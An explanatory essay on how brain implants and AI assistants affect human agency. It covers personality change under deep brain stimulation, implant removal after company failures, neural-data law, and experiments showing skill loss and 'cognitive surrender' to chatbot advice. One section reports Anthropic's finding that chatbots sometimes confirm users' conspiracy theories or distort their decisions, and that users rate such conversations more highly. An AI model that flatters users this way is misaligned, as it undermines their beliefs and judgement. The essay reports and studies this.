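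The usual test of autonomy, asking whether the person would accept the change on reflection, is less useful here because stimulation may have altered the person who answers. Doctors can sometimes avoid this problem by asking once with the stimulation on and again with it off. In 2004, another Dutch team reported doing so with a 62-year-old man who had Parkinson's. With stimulation he could move, but he was manic and ran up debts, while without it he was clear-headed but bedridden. While clear-headed, he chose to have stimulation, although it meant living in a psychiatric hospital. His choice is convincing because he made it with the stimulation off and knew what both lives were like.

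This method fails when the patient can't judge clearly in either state. Kenneally reports that a woman in a trial of stimulation for depression wrote to Gilbert in 2013. After her operation she had felt detached from herself and become suicidal. Her doctors wanted to remove the implant, but she wanted to keep it because she thought it might still help. They told her she wasn't competent to decide. They had reason to doubt her judgement both before the operation, when she was depressed, and after it, when she was suicidal. But Gilbert found her long emails coherent and rational, and a patient can be very ill and still have good reasons for what she wants.

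### How often do people change?

Cases like these can't show how common personality change is. Kenneally cites a 2006 French study in which, two years after the operation, 65% of patients had suffered a breakdown in their marriage or relationship and 64% wanted to leave their careers. One said he felt like RoboCop, under remote control. The study followed only 29 people with Parkinson's. Neither percentage gives a whole number of people out of 29, so both probably describe smaller groups, such as those who had a partner or a job. The patients' intellect and depression scores were no worse than before, and their anxiety had improved in some respects, so the usual clinical tests could have missed the problems at home.

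It's also unclear how much of this the stimulation caused directly. Gilbert suspects that some couples had built their relationship around the illness and that recovery upset it. If so, stimulation affected the relationship indirectly, by improving the patient's movement. Doctors also often reduce patients' dopamine drugs after surgery. Those drugs can make people impulsive, and reducing them can make people apathetic. To separate these causes, researchers would need to interview patients and their relatives before surgery, and compare them with similar patients who received only drugs.

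In a 2018 paper, Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,535 articles to see what supported the claim that deep brain stimulation changes personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or the self. They found that more and more theoretical papers mentioned such changes, but there were few first-hand studies, and much of the evidence came from single cases. They described the debate as a speculative bubble that might need deflating. They still took patients' reports seriously and called for better ways to measure the changes.

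The Day quotes Judy Illes, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, as saying that she doesn't believe implants change who people fundamentally perceive themselves to be. That may be true of most patients. But in the 1999 case the patient's wish came and went with the current, which is good evidence that stimulation can alter what someone wants. Nobody has reliable figures for how often this happens in daily life.

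### When a device goes beyond what its user agreed to

A closed-loop device could, in principle, alter someone's wishes without anyone deciding that it should. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (June 2026) asked in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* whether such a device could violate its user's rights over her own mind.

They imagine patient X, who agrees to an implant for depression. She knows that its software learns and will adjust the stimulation. Her doctors tell her the implant will act on the serotonin system, as her antidepressants did. After several months, the device detects the start of a depressive episode and stimulates her brain's dopamine reward circuits instead. This averts the episode, but she becomes euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself.

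Tesink and colleagues argue that her consent probably didn't cover this. If a surgeon removing an ovarian cyst notices suspicious spots and carries out a second, non-urgent procedure, the patient's consent to the cyst removal doesn't cover it. In the same way, agreeing to a device that adapts doesn't mean agreeing to everything it might do.

It is less clear who has wronged her. Tesink and colleagues think that the designer loses control as the software learns, and that the doctor may discover the new stimulation only after it has taken effect. The doctor can switch the device off, but a nurse who could stop a surgeon isn't the one performing the operation. That leaves the device itself, which on their account infringes X's rights only if three conditions hold:

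1. It significantly alters her mental states without her consent.
2. It is a moral agent. Flashes of lightning might trigger a seizure, but lightning can't violate anyone's rights.
3. It is a separate agent from X, because people ordinarily hold these rights only against others.

To meet the second condition, they assume an undemanding theory of moral agency. Under this theory, a system must act without direct control, interact and adapt, but it need not be conscious or open to blame. They acknowledge that many philosophers require more.

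The third condition is the most unusual part of the argument. If X and the device are two agents, the device has infringed her rights, but if it has become part of her agency, the euphoria doesn't infringe them any more than a memory that pops into her head would. Tesink and colleagues also consider a hybrid, in which person and device sometimes act as one and sometimes separately. Whether the device infringed her rights then depends on how they were acting at the time, which may be impossible to tell.

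The problem with this result is that a patient's protection would weaken as the device became more involved in her thinking. Suppose that one version of patient X has had the implant for a few months and thinks of it as foreign, while another has had it for ten years and it shapes most of her moods. Both experience the same euphoria and the same loss of self-control. If the device has become part of the second woman's agency, only the first can say that it infringed her rights, even though it affects the second woman's mind more. Tesink and colleagues recognize the risk of too little protection and suggest that other safeguards may be needed where rights don't apply.

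One could add the condition that the device counts as part of X's agency only when she would, on reflection, accept its effects. She would presumably reject a euphoria that took away her self-control, so she would keep her right. But people also reject some of their own moods, such as jealousy, without thinking those moods came from someone else. The added condition would therefore treat the implant differently from the rest of her brain, and anyone defending the condition would need to explain why.

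It may be simpler to focus on the people who built the device. If a car's brakes fail because the maker never tested them, we can blame the maker without deciding whether the car is an agent. Tesink and colleagues consider making the software consult a doctor before certain actions, but say the delay could be harmful when a seizure is starting. A fixed limit on where and how strongly a device may stimulate causes no delay, and the Parkinson's systems already limit the strength of the current.

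Science News' *A custom brain implant lifted a woman's severe depression* describes a real case that supports this answer. An experimental device interrupted brain activity linked to the woman's low mood. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, first identified which activity the device should detect and where it should stimulate. It responded with six-second bursts, up to 300 a day, or 30 minutes in total. She didn't approve each burst, but she could agree to a known response in a known place. Patient X's device could reach the reward circuits only because somebody had placed electrodes where they could affect those circuits and had let the software control the electrodes.

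Such limits matter because the user may be unable to protect herself. Kamienski points out in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface* that people usually feel the effects of caffeine, whereas a closed-loop device works below awareness. X might have a switch that turns off the stimulation but never realize she has a reason to use it.

### The woman who wanted to keep her implant

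Losing a brain implant harmed Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy. In 2010 she joined a trial of the implant, made by the Seattle company NeuroVista, which recorded activity from the surface of her brain without stimulating it. A handheld unit showed a red light when a seizure was likely, and she then took a pill that prevented the seizure. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life* (2023) reports that she had been having about three seizures a month and had none during the trial.

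The device therefore left every decision to her, yet she told Gilbert that it had become her and that she had found herself with it. Then NeuroVista, which had spent $70 million, failed to find more investors. Leggett tried to buy the implant, and her husband offered to take out a second mortgage to pay for it, but surgeons removed it. "I miss my device," she told Kenneally in tears more than six years later.

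Her reaction was unusual. The device predicted seizures very well for only three of the ten patients who completed the trial. It correctly warned another participant, Hannah Galvin, of as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, which neither she nor her doctors had known about. She came to hate the device, sank into depression and was relieved to have it removed. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, a study of six users by Gilbert and colleagues, four reported a greater sense of control over their daily activities, but only one described fusing with the device.

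Leggett's grief doesn't prove that the implant was literally part of her. She might have grieved as much for a drug that stopped her seizures if its maker had withdrawn it. This matters because Marcello Ienca, an ethicist who co-wrote a report on her case, argues that if a device can become part of the self, nobody should remove it without consent except for medical necessity. He compares such a removal to taking an organ. Someone who rejects the comparison can still think that Leggett suffered a serious loss of agency, because others took away her ability to drive, make plans and leave the house without fear.

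NeuroVista had reasons to remove the implant. The battery was designed to last three years, a lead could break or the site could become infected, and the company would no longer exist to help. *The ethics of explantation* notes that taking out an implant is both an operation and the end of a treatment. Patients can normally refuse an operation, but they can't always insist that a treatment continue. If Leggett had refused surgery, she would have kept an implant that soon stopped working.

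Better consent procedures wouldn't have solved this problem either. *Consent in flux* argues that a person's advance agreement to have a device removed can be valid and still not settle whether it should be removed once she has come to rely on it. It proposes asking participants for their consent again at intervals, and treating a decision to leave a study as separate from consent to removal. These changes would have given Leggett a chance to be heard, but they wouldn't have provided a new battery for her device.

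Her seizures returned after her implant came out. But during the trial, without the confusion that used to follow each seizure, she had learned to recognize the early signs. By 2020, when Kenneally met her, she took a pill whenever she noticed a "flip-floppy" feeling, and she was free of seizures. In Krakauer's terms, the device had been partly complementary, because it left her with a skill she hadn't had before.

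### Argus II and the difference from a hand tool

Users of the Argus II retinal implant lost the support of its maker, the American company Second Sight, while they still had the implants. The system sent images from a camera on a pair of glasses to a small computer on the user's belt and then to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patterns of light and dark, which helped some of them find a doorway or follow a painted line. More than 350 people received the implant. Second Sight stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when the company nearly went bankrupt. In 2022 Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in IEEE Spectrum that users could no longer count on repairs or technical help. When one man's processor broke, he had to find help through other patients and doctors.

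These users were vulnerable because their vision depended on a company that could fail. Nobody set out to exploit them, so this isn't hostile scaffolding in Timms and Spurrett's sense. A hammer can break or get lost, but it still works if its manufacturer goes out of business, and any competent carpenter can fit a new handle. Nobody can switch it off or alter it remotely. Leggett's implant, by contrast, needed a battery, outside computers to tune its predictions, and specialists who understood it.

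Outside control also has benefits. Participants in ADAPT-PD already had implants that delivered constant stimulation before researchers turned on the adaptive setting. An update can improve a device without new electrodes in the brain, but whoever can update it can also make changes the user doesn't want. We therefore need to know whether a user can stop her device, who else can stop or change it, and whether she can prevent them.

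### "Did I think that?"

Someone who regains movement through an implant could have more to lose than Leggett did. In an abstract for his 2025 talk, Gilbert describes a trial participant paralysed in all four limbs who came to feel part of the system. He calls this state "being-of-the-loop" and thinks the user and AI together develop a new agency that neither could achieve alone.

According to the slides, the participant said the movements felt more natural with practice and brought a sense of freedom. But the system sometimes produced a movement without a command, which left the participant wondering, "Did I think that?" At other times the participant felt sure they had done a task perfectly, but the feedback showed otherwise. This is the loss of self-trust that Schönau and colleagues include in their map. Stored decoder scores could help here, as they could with a disputed sentence.

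The participant also expected that removing the device would be like the trauma that followed the original spinal injury. That loss hadn't happened, but Leggett's experience makes the prediction believable. Gilbert warns of overreliance, "borderline addiction" and distress when users are suddenly disconnected. Most people would be distressed to lose the use of their hands a second time, so distress alone isn't a sign of addiction. Signs of addiction would include using the device when it no longer helped, or neglecting other things to use it. The account also concerns a single patient, and Gilbert himself complained in 2018 that the field relied too heavily on single cases.

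### What the law protects

In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to require science and technology to respect people's physical and psychological integrity. The amendment also requires legislators to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The Supreme Court applied it in August 2023, in a case brought by Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed the change. Girardi had bought a brain-recording headset from the American company Emotiv and objected to how the company stored and used his data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

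A provision like Chile's could help patient X, because a court wouldn't have to decide whether her implant was an agent before asking whether the company or hospital had failed to protect her psychological integrity. Leggett could have argued that forced removal violated her psychological integrity. But a court can't make a bankrupt company produce batteries, and deleting Leggett's data would have worked against her, because the software had learned to predict her seizures from those recordings.

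UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. According to *Consent in flux*, it is the first of its kind and sets out principles to protect mental integrity and cognitive liberty, roughly the freedom to control one's own mind. It doesn't bind companies, so it would give these patients no claim in court unless their governments made it law. It could still influence the ethics committees that approve trials. A committee could have refused to let NeuroVista implant anyone until it had shown who would pay for the devices if the company failed.

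US state laws are more specific but cover less. California and Colorado added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California lets consumers limit what companies do with such data. Colorado requires companies to get consent before processing it, but only if they use or intend to use it to identify someone. These two laws would help someone in Girardi's position, but they largely exempt medical records and clinical research that other rules already cover, so they would do little for Leggett or patient X. They also regulate information recorded from the nervous system rather than stimulation of it, so they would hardly affect users of Argus II, which sent signals into the eye.

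In *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain–Computer Interfaces*, Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues want the European Union to go further by revising its rules on medical devices and recognizing rights over the mind. New rights would strengthen a patient's case against someone who interferes with her brain, but Leggett and the Argus II users needed someone to keep their devices working. Regulators could require companies to set aside money for repairs before the first operation, and to release their software and designs if they close. Without such a duty, an Argus II user whose glasses break may be unable to get a spare part, even if she has a right to mental integrity.

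## Whether people keep their skill and judgement when they think with AI

An Argus II user knows at once when her glasses stop working. Someone who does much of her thinking with a chatbot could lose some skill or judgement without noticing, because she can still read, write and decide without it, though perhaps less well than before. Most coupling between people and computers is of this second kind, which requires a phone or laptop rather than surgery. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that coursework alone makes up about one in eight conversations on a major chatbot platform.

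Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing mental work to something outside the head. Writing a shopping list is an example, and so is asking a chatbot whether to accept a job. Researchers who study what offloading does to people can measure:

- assisted performance, or how well someone does with the tool
- unaided ability, or how well she does without it
- control over the decision, or whether her own judgement still settles the answer

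People's performance with AI, their skill without it and their judgement about when to check it don't always change together. A student may hand in better homework with a chatbot's help and then do worse in the exam. A doctor may keep all her skill and still accept a program's wrong diagnosis because she has stopped checking.

As with the driver and her satnav, to show that someone has lost a skill we have to compare what she can do alone before using the tool (K₀) with what she can do alone afterwards (K₁). But many experiments measure only K₁, comparing people who had AI with people who didn't. Suppose both groups start at 40 marks, and the AI users finish at 50 while the others finish at 60. The AI users have learned less than the others, but they haven't lost any skill.

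### Search engines and satnavs

The worry is older than chatbots. In 2011 Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner had volunteers type trivia into a computer. Volunteers who thought the computer would save the trivia recalled less of it later than those who thought the computer would erase it. In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) gives the usual interpretation, that people who expect to find information again may remember its location better than its content.

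Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. In 2018 a large replication project repeated another experiment from the same paper, which tested whether hard questions make people think of computers, and found no effect. In 2021 Schooler and Storm found that people remember saved information less well, but only if they have reason to trust the computer to save it. That is a sensible way to use a limited memory, and it doesn't show that people become worse at remembering in general.

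The evidence on navigation is a little more worrying. In 2008 Toru Ishikawa and colleagues found that people who had walked a route with GPS drew less accurate maps of it than people who had walked it once with a guide. In 2020 Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers and found that those who had relied on GPS more had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. That sample is very small, and the drivers chose how much to use GPS, so something else may explain the steeper decline.

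### Learning less with help

Researchers studying AI can avoid that problem by choosing at random who gets help. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with about a thousand high-school students in Turkey, who practised mathematics and then took an exam without AI. Some practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, and some with neither.

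According to Fan, students who used the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower in the exam than students who had no AI. Students who used the version that gave hints scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions very successful, but neither helped students do better on their own.

The researchers gave the hint version the right answer to each problem and notes on common mistakes, so it was more accurate and also gave less away. The study therefore doesn't show that hints are safe and solutions are harmful, and the exam can't rule out a small harm from the hints.

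For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 adults who already programmed regularly in Python. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. In one pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

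The people with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check what an AI system writes. The assistant also did not save a significant amount of time on average, although Anthropic, which sells coding assistants and whose researchers ran the trial, says that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%. Several participants spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant.

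Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked:

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
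| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups in the top and bottom rows both let the assistant write the code, but the two people in the bottom row spent about four and a half minutes longer and scored more than twice as high. These groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to work. Someone curious enough to ask follow-up questions might have done well on the quiz anyway.

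A likely reason for the overall gap is that people without AI made more errors and had to fix them. Psychologists call such obstacles "desirable difficulties" because they slow people down during practice but help them remember. If that is right, people learn less when an assistant removes the difficulty. Shen and Tamkin expect the effect to be larger with AI agents, because people can have an agent do the work without writing careful questions.

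Their quiz came straight after the task, so it couldn't show whether the gap lasts. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui (2025) that gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days later. Those who had studied with unrestricted use of a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that AI help improved performance at first but reduced it by about 0.42 standard deviations once the help was gone. With an effect of that size, about 66% of people who had no help would do better than the average person who had it. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

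Outside the laboratory, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) studied 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their results improved on unsupervised tests but worsened on supervised ones. Nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT, but the pattern fits a rise in assisted performance and a decline in unaided ability.

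### Essays and brain recordings

The most famous study of this kind is one of the hardest to interpret. Natalia Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 54 people to write essays over three sessions with ChatGPT, a search engine or no help. Scalp electrodes showed that activity in different parts of the brain was least closely linked in the ChatGPT group. In the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group couldn't quote correctly from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

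Eighteen people came back for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had written unaided could use it. Activity across brain regions was less closely linked in the former ChatGPT users than in the other group. The team called this an accumulation of "cognitive debt".

Critics have objected to the small sample and to the analysis of the brain recordings. The comparison in the fourth session is especially weak because the former ChatGPT users were writing unaided for the first time in the study, whereas the others had already done so three times. Practice alone could have produced the difference. Lower brain activity during an easier task also isn't damage. Someone multiplying with a calculator presumably uses her brain less than someone doing it in her head, but that doesn't mean the calculator has harmed her. Kosmyna's team itself asked journalists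 not to write that ChatGPT makes people stupid.

Most of the study measured brain activity during the task, which isn't one of the three things listed earlier. The result about quotations is more solid, but it shows only that people don't remember sentences they didn't compose. This matters if people are writing to learn something, but much less if they are writing a routine letter.

### Losing a skill one already had

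None of these experiments shows an expert getting worse. The best evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and in most randomized trials doctors detected more adenomas while it was running.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed colonoscopies without AI after they had started using it. At four Polish centres that had introduced AI for some examinations, they compared those done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. Given the number of patients, the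 true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

Budzyń's study measured doctors' unaided ability in real medical work, so its result is more troubling than one from a quiz. But the study didn't randomly assign patients to AI, and the number of colonoscopies at these centres nearly doubled between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas even without AI.

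The fall could also have come from a change in attention, without any loss of skill. A doctor who is used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot may search less carefully when no boxes appear, and might recover within a week of working alone. If she has become worse at recognizing adenomas, recovery would take longer. Following the same doctors over several months without AI could show which explanation is right.

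In 2023, Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about a month. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) summarizes how Kreitmeir and Raschky used the ban to study 36,000 people on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. During the ban, experienced programmers became slightly slower at routine tasks, while less experienced ones got faster and their code improved. This suggests that ChatGPT had been hindering beginners, perhaps because they couldn't tell when it was wrong. The study doesn't show that AI leaves skills intact, since ChatGPT was only four months old and people had had little time to lose any.

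### When people follow wrong answers

People can keep a skill and still not use it. Shaw and Nave tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

In their first experiment, 359 people solved seven such puzzles. Two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. People without the chatbot got 45.8% right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was not. When people consulted it, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. People with the chatbot were also more confident than people working alone, although about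 half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI system's answer with little or no scrutiny. They contrast it with offloading, where the person uses the tool but keeps evaluating. Their figure of 79.8% overstates cognitive surrender. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people working alone were wrong more than half the time, so many who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it.

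The drop in accuracy is a better guide. When the chatbot was wrong, access to it lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those puzzles. If it affected only the answers of people who consulted it, the cost per consultation was:

14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

So a wrong answer from the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly 27 of every 100 consultations, which is still a lot for puzzles that people can check in a few seconds. For example, if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, not the $1.10 given in the puzzle.

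The same figures show why people might reasonably rely on a chatbot. Access raised accuracy by 25.2 points when it was right and lowered it by 14.3 when it was wrong. If people used it in the same way however reliable it was, access would improve their average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time:

14.3 / (25.2 + 14.3) ≈ 0.36

Assisted performance can therefore rise while people give up control over individual answers, and they may not mind until a mistake is expensive.

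People can recover some of this control. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for right answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without payment or feedback. They evidently could do better when they had a reason to, though they still followed most of the wrong advice. Across all three experiments combined, people who trusted AI more were more easily misled. Automatic trust is one of the conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind, so the people who come closest to meeting that condition with a chatbot are also the most easily misled by it.

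### Saying "I don't know"

Another part of judgement is knowing when not to answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered hard questions about visual details in films or declined to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions, and people who could ask it declined 3%. In another, the AI's answers appeared automatically, and people hardly ever declined.

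In the second of their studies, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If p is the chance of being right, the expected gain from answering is:

0.10p − 0.10(1 − p)

Answering a question has a positive expected payoff only if the chance of being right is above one half. With money at stake, people with access to AI declined to answer 2% of the questions. They rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, but got only 17% right.

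Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may alter the threshold at which people think they know enough to answer. A simpler explanation that fits their numbers is that AI may have left the threshold unchanged but convinced people that they had reached it. If we read the confidence of 73.5 among people with AI as a 73.5% chance of being right, answering was the sensible choice. If anything, people without AI answered too readily, since their average confidence was 37.7 and they declined only 21% of the questions. Telling people to be more cautious would do little if they already think they are being cautious, but an assistant that shows how uncertain its answers are might help.

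Participants had no easy way to know that the AI's advice was bad on these questions, and people who had mostly had good answers from chatbots would expect another one. This weakens the researchers' argument that relying on the AI can't have been sensible because its advice was bad. The model was also weaker than the best available. When the team tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Better models make such trust more reasonable on average, but also give people less practice at noticing mistakes.

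### When users hand over personal decisions

Many of the decisions that matter most to agency don't have right answers, unlike film trivia and puzzles. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of conversations with its chatbot Claude, looks for signs that users are handing over judgement about their own lives. It distinguishes between distorted beliefs, value judgements and actions. For example, the chatbot distorts a user's beliefs when it confirms their conspiracy theory. A user who asks the chatbot to decide whether her partner is a bad person risks a distorted value judgement. A user who sends her partner a message the chatbot wrote, without considering whether it expresses what she means, risks a distorted action.

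Anthropic's researchers used AI to sort about 1.5 million conversations. They found a serious risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorted value judgements in one in 2,100 and of distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder cases were much more common. Because millions of people talk to chatbots every day, even the serious cases add up to a large number. Users also tended to rate conversations with these risks more highly than others, so a company that trained its chatbot to please users might make the problem worse.

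The study can show only a risk that users lose control over their decisions, because researchers can't tell from a transcript what a user did next or whether she had already made up her mind. Someone who asks for help with a difficult message may just be bad at writing such messages. To find out whether the decision was hers, researchers would have to ask her later, ideally after she had seen how it turned out.

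### What the helpful versions had in common

Some trials found that AI help left people better at working alone. Fan describes one by Contractor and Reyes (2026), in which 211 students took supervised tests. Students who had been given access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests taken without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. Mainly students who had asked the assistant to explain things benefited. Those who had used it to produce text lost their gains when they could no longer use it.

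In a trial by Kumar and colleagues (2026), 968 adults practised responding to other people with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts and guided them, reversing the usual roles. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of what the researchers measured, which is a large effect. Because the AI never did the task for them, they got all the practice.

These results suggest that people should make the first attempt themselves and use AI to explain or criticize. But leaving learners to do everything can also fail, because beginners often don't know how to act on a question like "How could you improve this?" Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback during a semester. Students who got only questions to reflect on were much less likely to revise their work than those who got direct advice, and a mixture of the two worked best.

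Making people give reasons may help them keep control of decisions. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students decided whether to accept an AI system's suggestions for their writing. Nearly a third of those using a design similar to commercial writing tools accepted every suggestion. Requiring students to write a reason for accepting a suggestion reduced uncritical acceptance, but requiring only extra clicks did not. Students often justified bad suggestions with vague praise, though, so the requirement may become a formality once people get used to it.

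This evidence is promising but thin. Only three of the trials in Fan's review randomly assigned different versions of the AI or its feedback. The others compared people who had chosen to use it in different ways, and keen students may be the ones who ask for explanations. Liang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 56 studies and found that only 21% had enough participants to meet minimum standards. AI companies now offer learning modes based on hints and questions, but Fan found no test published by mid-2026 of whether any of them helps people learn.

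### The pocket calculator

People who are relaxed about AI often point out that teachers once worried about calculators. The comparison is useful because researchers have studied calculators for decades. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined the results of 79 studies and found that, in most school years, students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching got better at doing sums on paper. But in the fourth year of school, when children are about nine, sustained use seemed to hold back average students. A 2003 review by Aimee Ellington also found no general harm to students' skills.

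Many adults are nevertheless slower at long division than their grandparents were. Hardly anyone considers this a loss of agency, and the reasons help distinguish a sensible division of labour from a harmful one. A person using a calculator decides what to calculate and why. She can catch a gross error because she knows, for example, that 667 × 999 must be slightly less than 667,000. No company can change how her calculator multiplies, and if it breaks, she can use any other. If she needed long division, she could relearn it in an afternoon.

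To test whether a loss is lasting, researchers could measure unaided ability a third time, after people have had a fair chance to practise without the tool, and call the result K₂. If K₂ is back at K₀, the loss was temporary. If it stays below K₀, the loss is lasting, though it affects agency only if the person still needs the skill, for example to check results. People who never had the skill are best compared with people who learned it without AI. None of the studies described here has run the whole test. The Polish doctors would be good candidates, because they need to be able to spot what the AI misses.

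A chatbot can be as harmless as a calculator when it does a job its user has chosen and can check, such as sorting a list of addresses. Gutoreva and colleagues argue that the danger is "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over evaluation without taking on a new role. By this standard, whether delegation does harm depends on what people do with the effort they save. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher whose AI system writes feedback on essays. She could use the time saved to help students act on the feedback, or the school could give her other work.

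A chatbot is no longer like a calculator when it also decides what to work out. The shop owner can check a sum in her delivery costs with a rough estimate, but to check whether her agent was right to drop the carrier, she has to know something about carriers, which she learned by dealing with them herself. If she hands over all such dealings, her knowledge will slowly go out of date, and she'll become less able to tell whether the agent is doing well. She could prevent this by handling a few contracts herself each year, though that would take up some of the time the agent saves.

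Beginners are in a worse position. An experienced programmer who delegates her coding knows how to judge the work and can take it back, but someone who delegates from her first day may never learn to judge it. Employers have little reason to pay for a beginner's slower, unaided practice if she can leave for a competitor once she is good. Fan cites economists who worry that automating junior tasks will remove the way juniors pick up skill. Firms could each make a sensible decision and together leave too few people able to check the machines.
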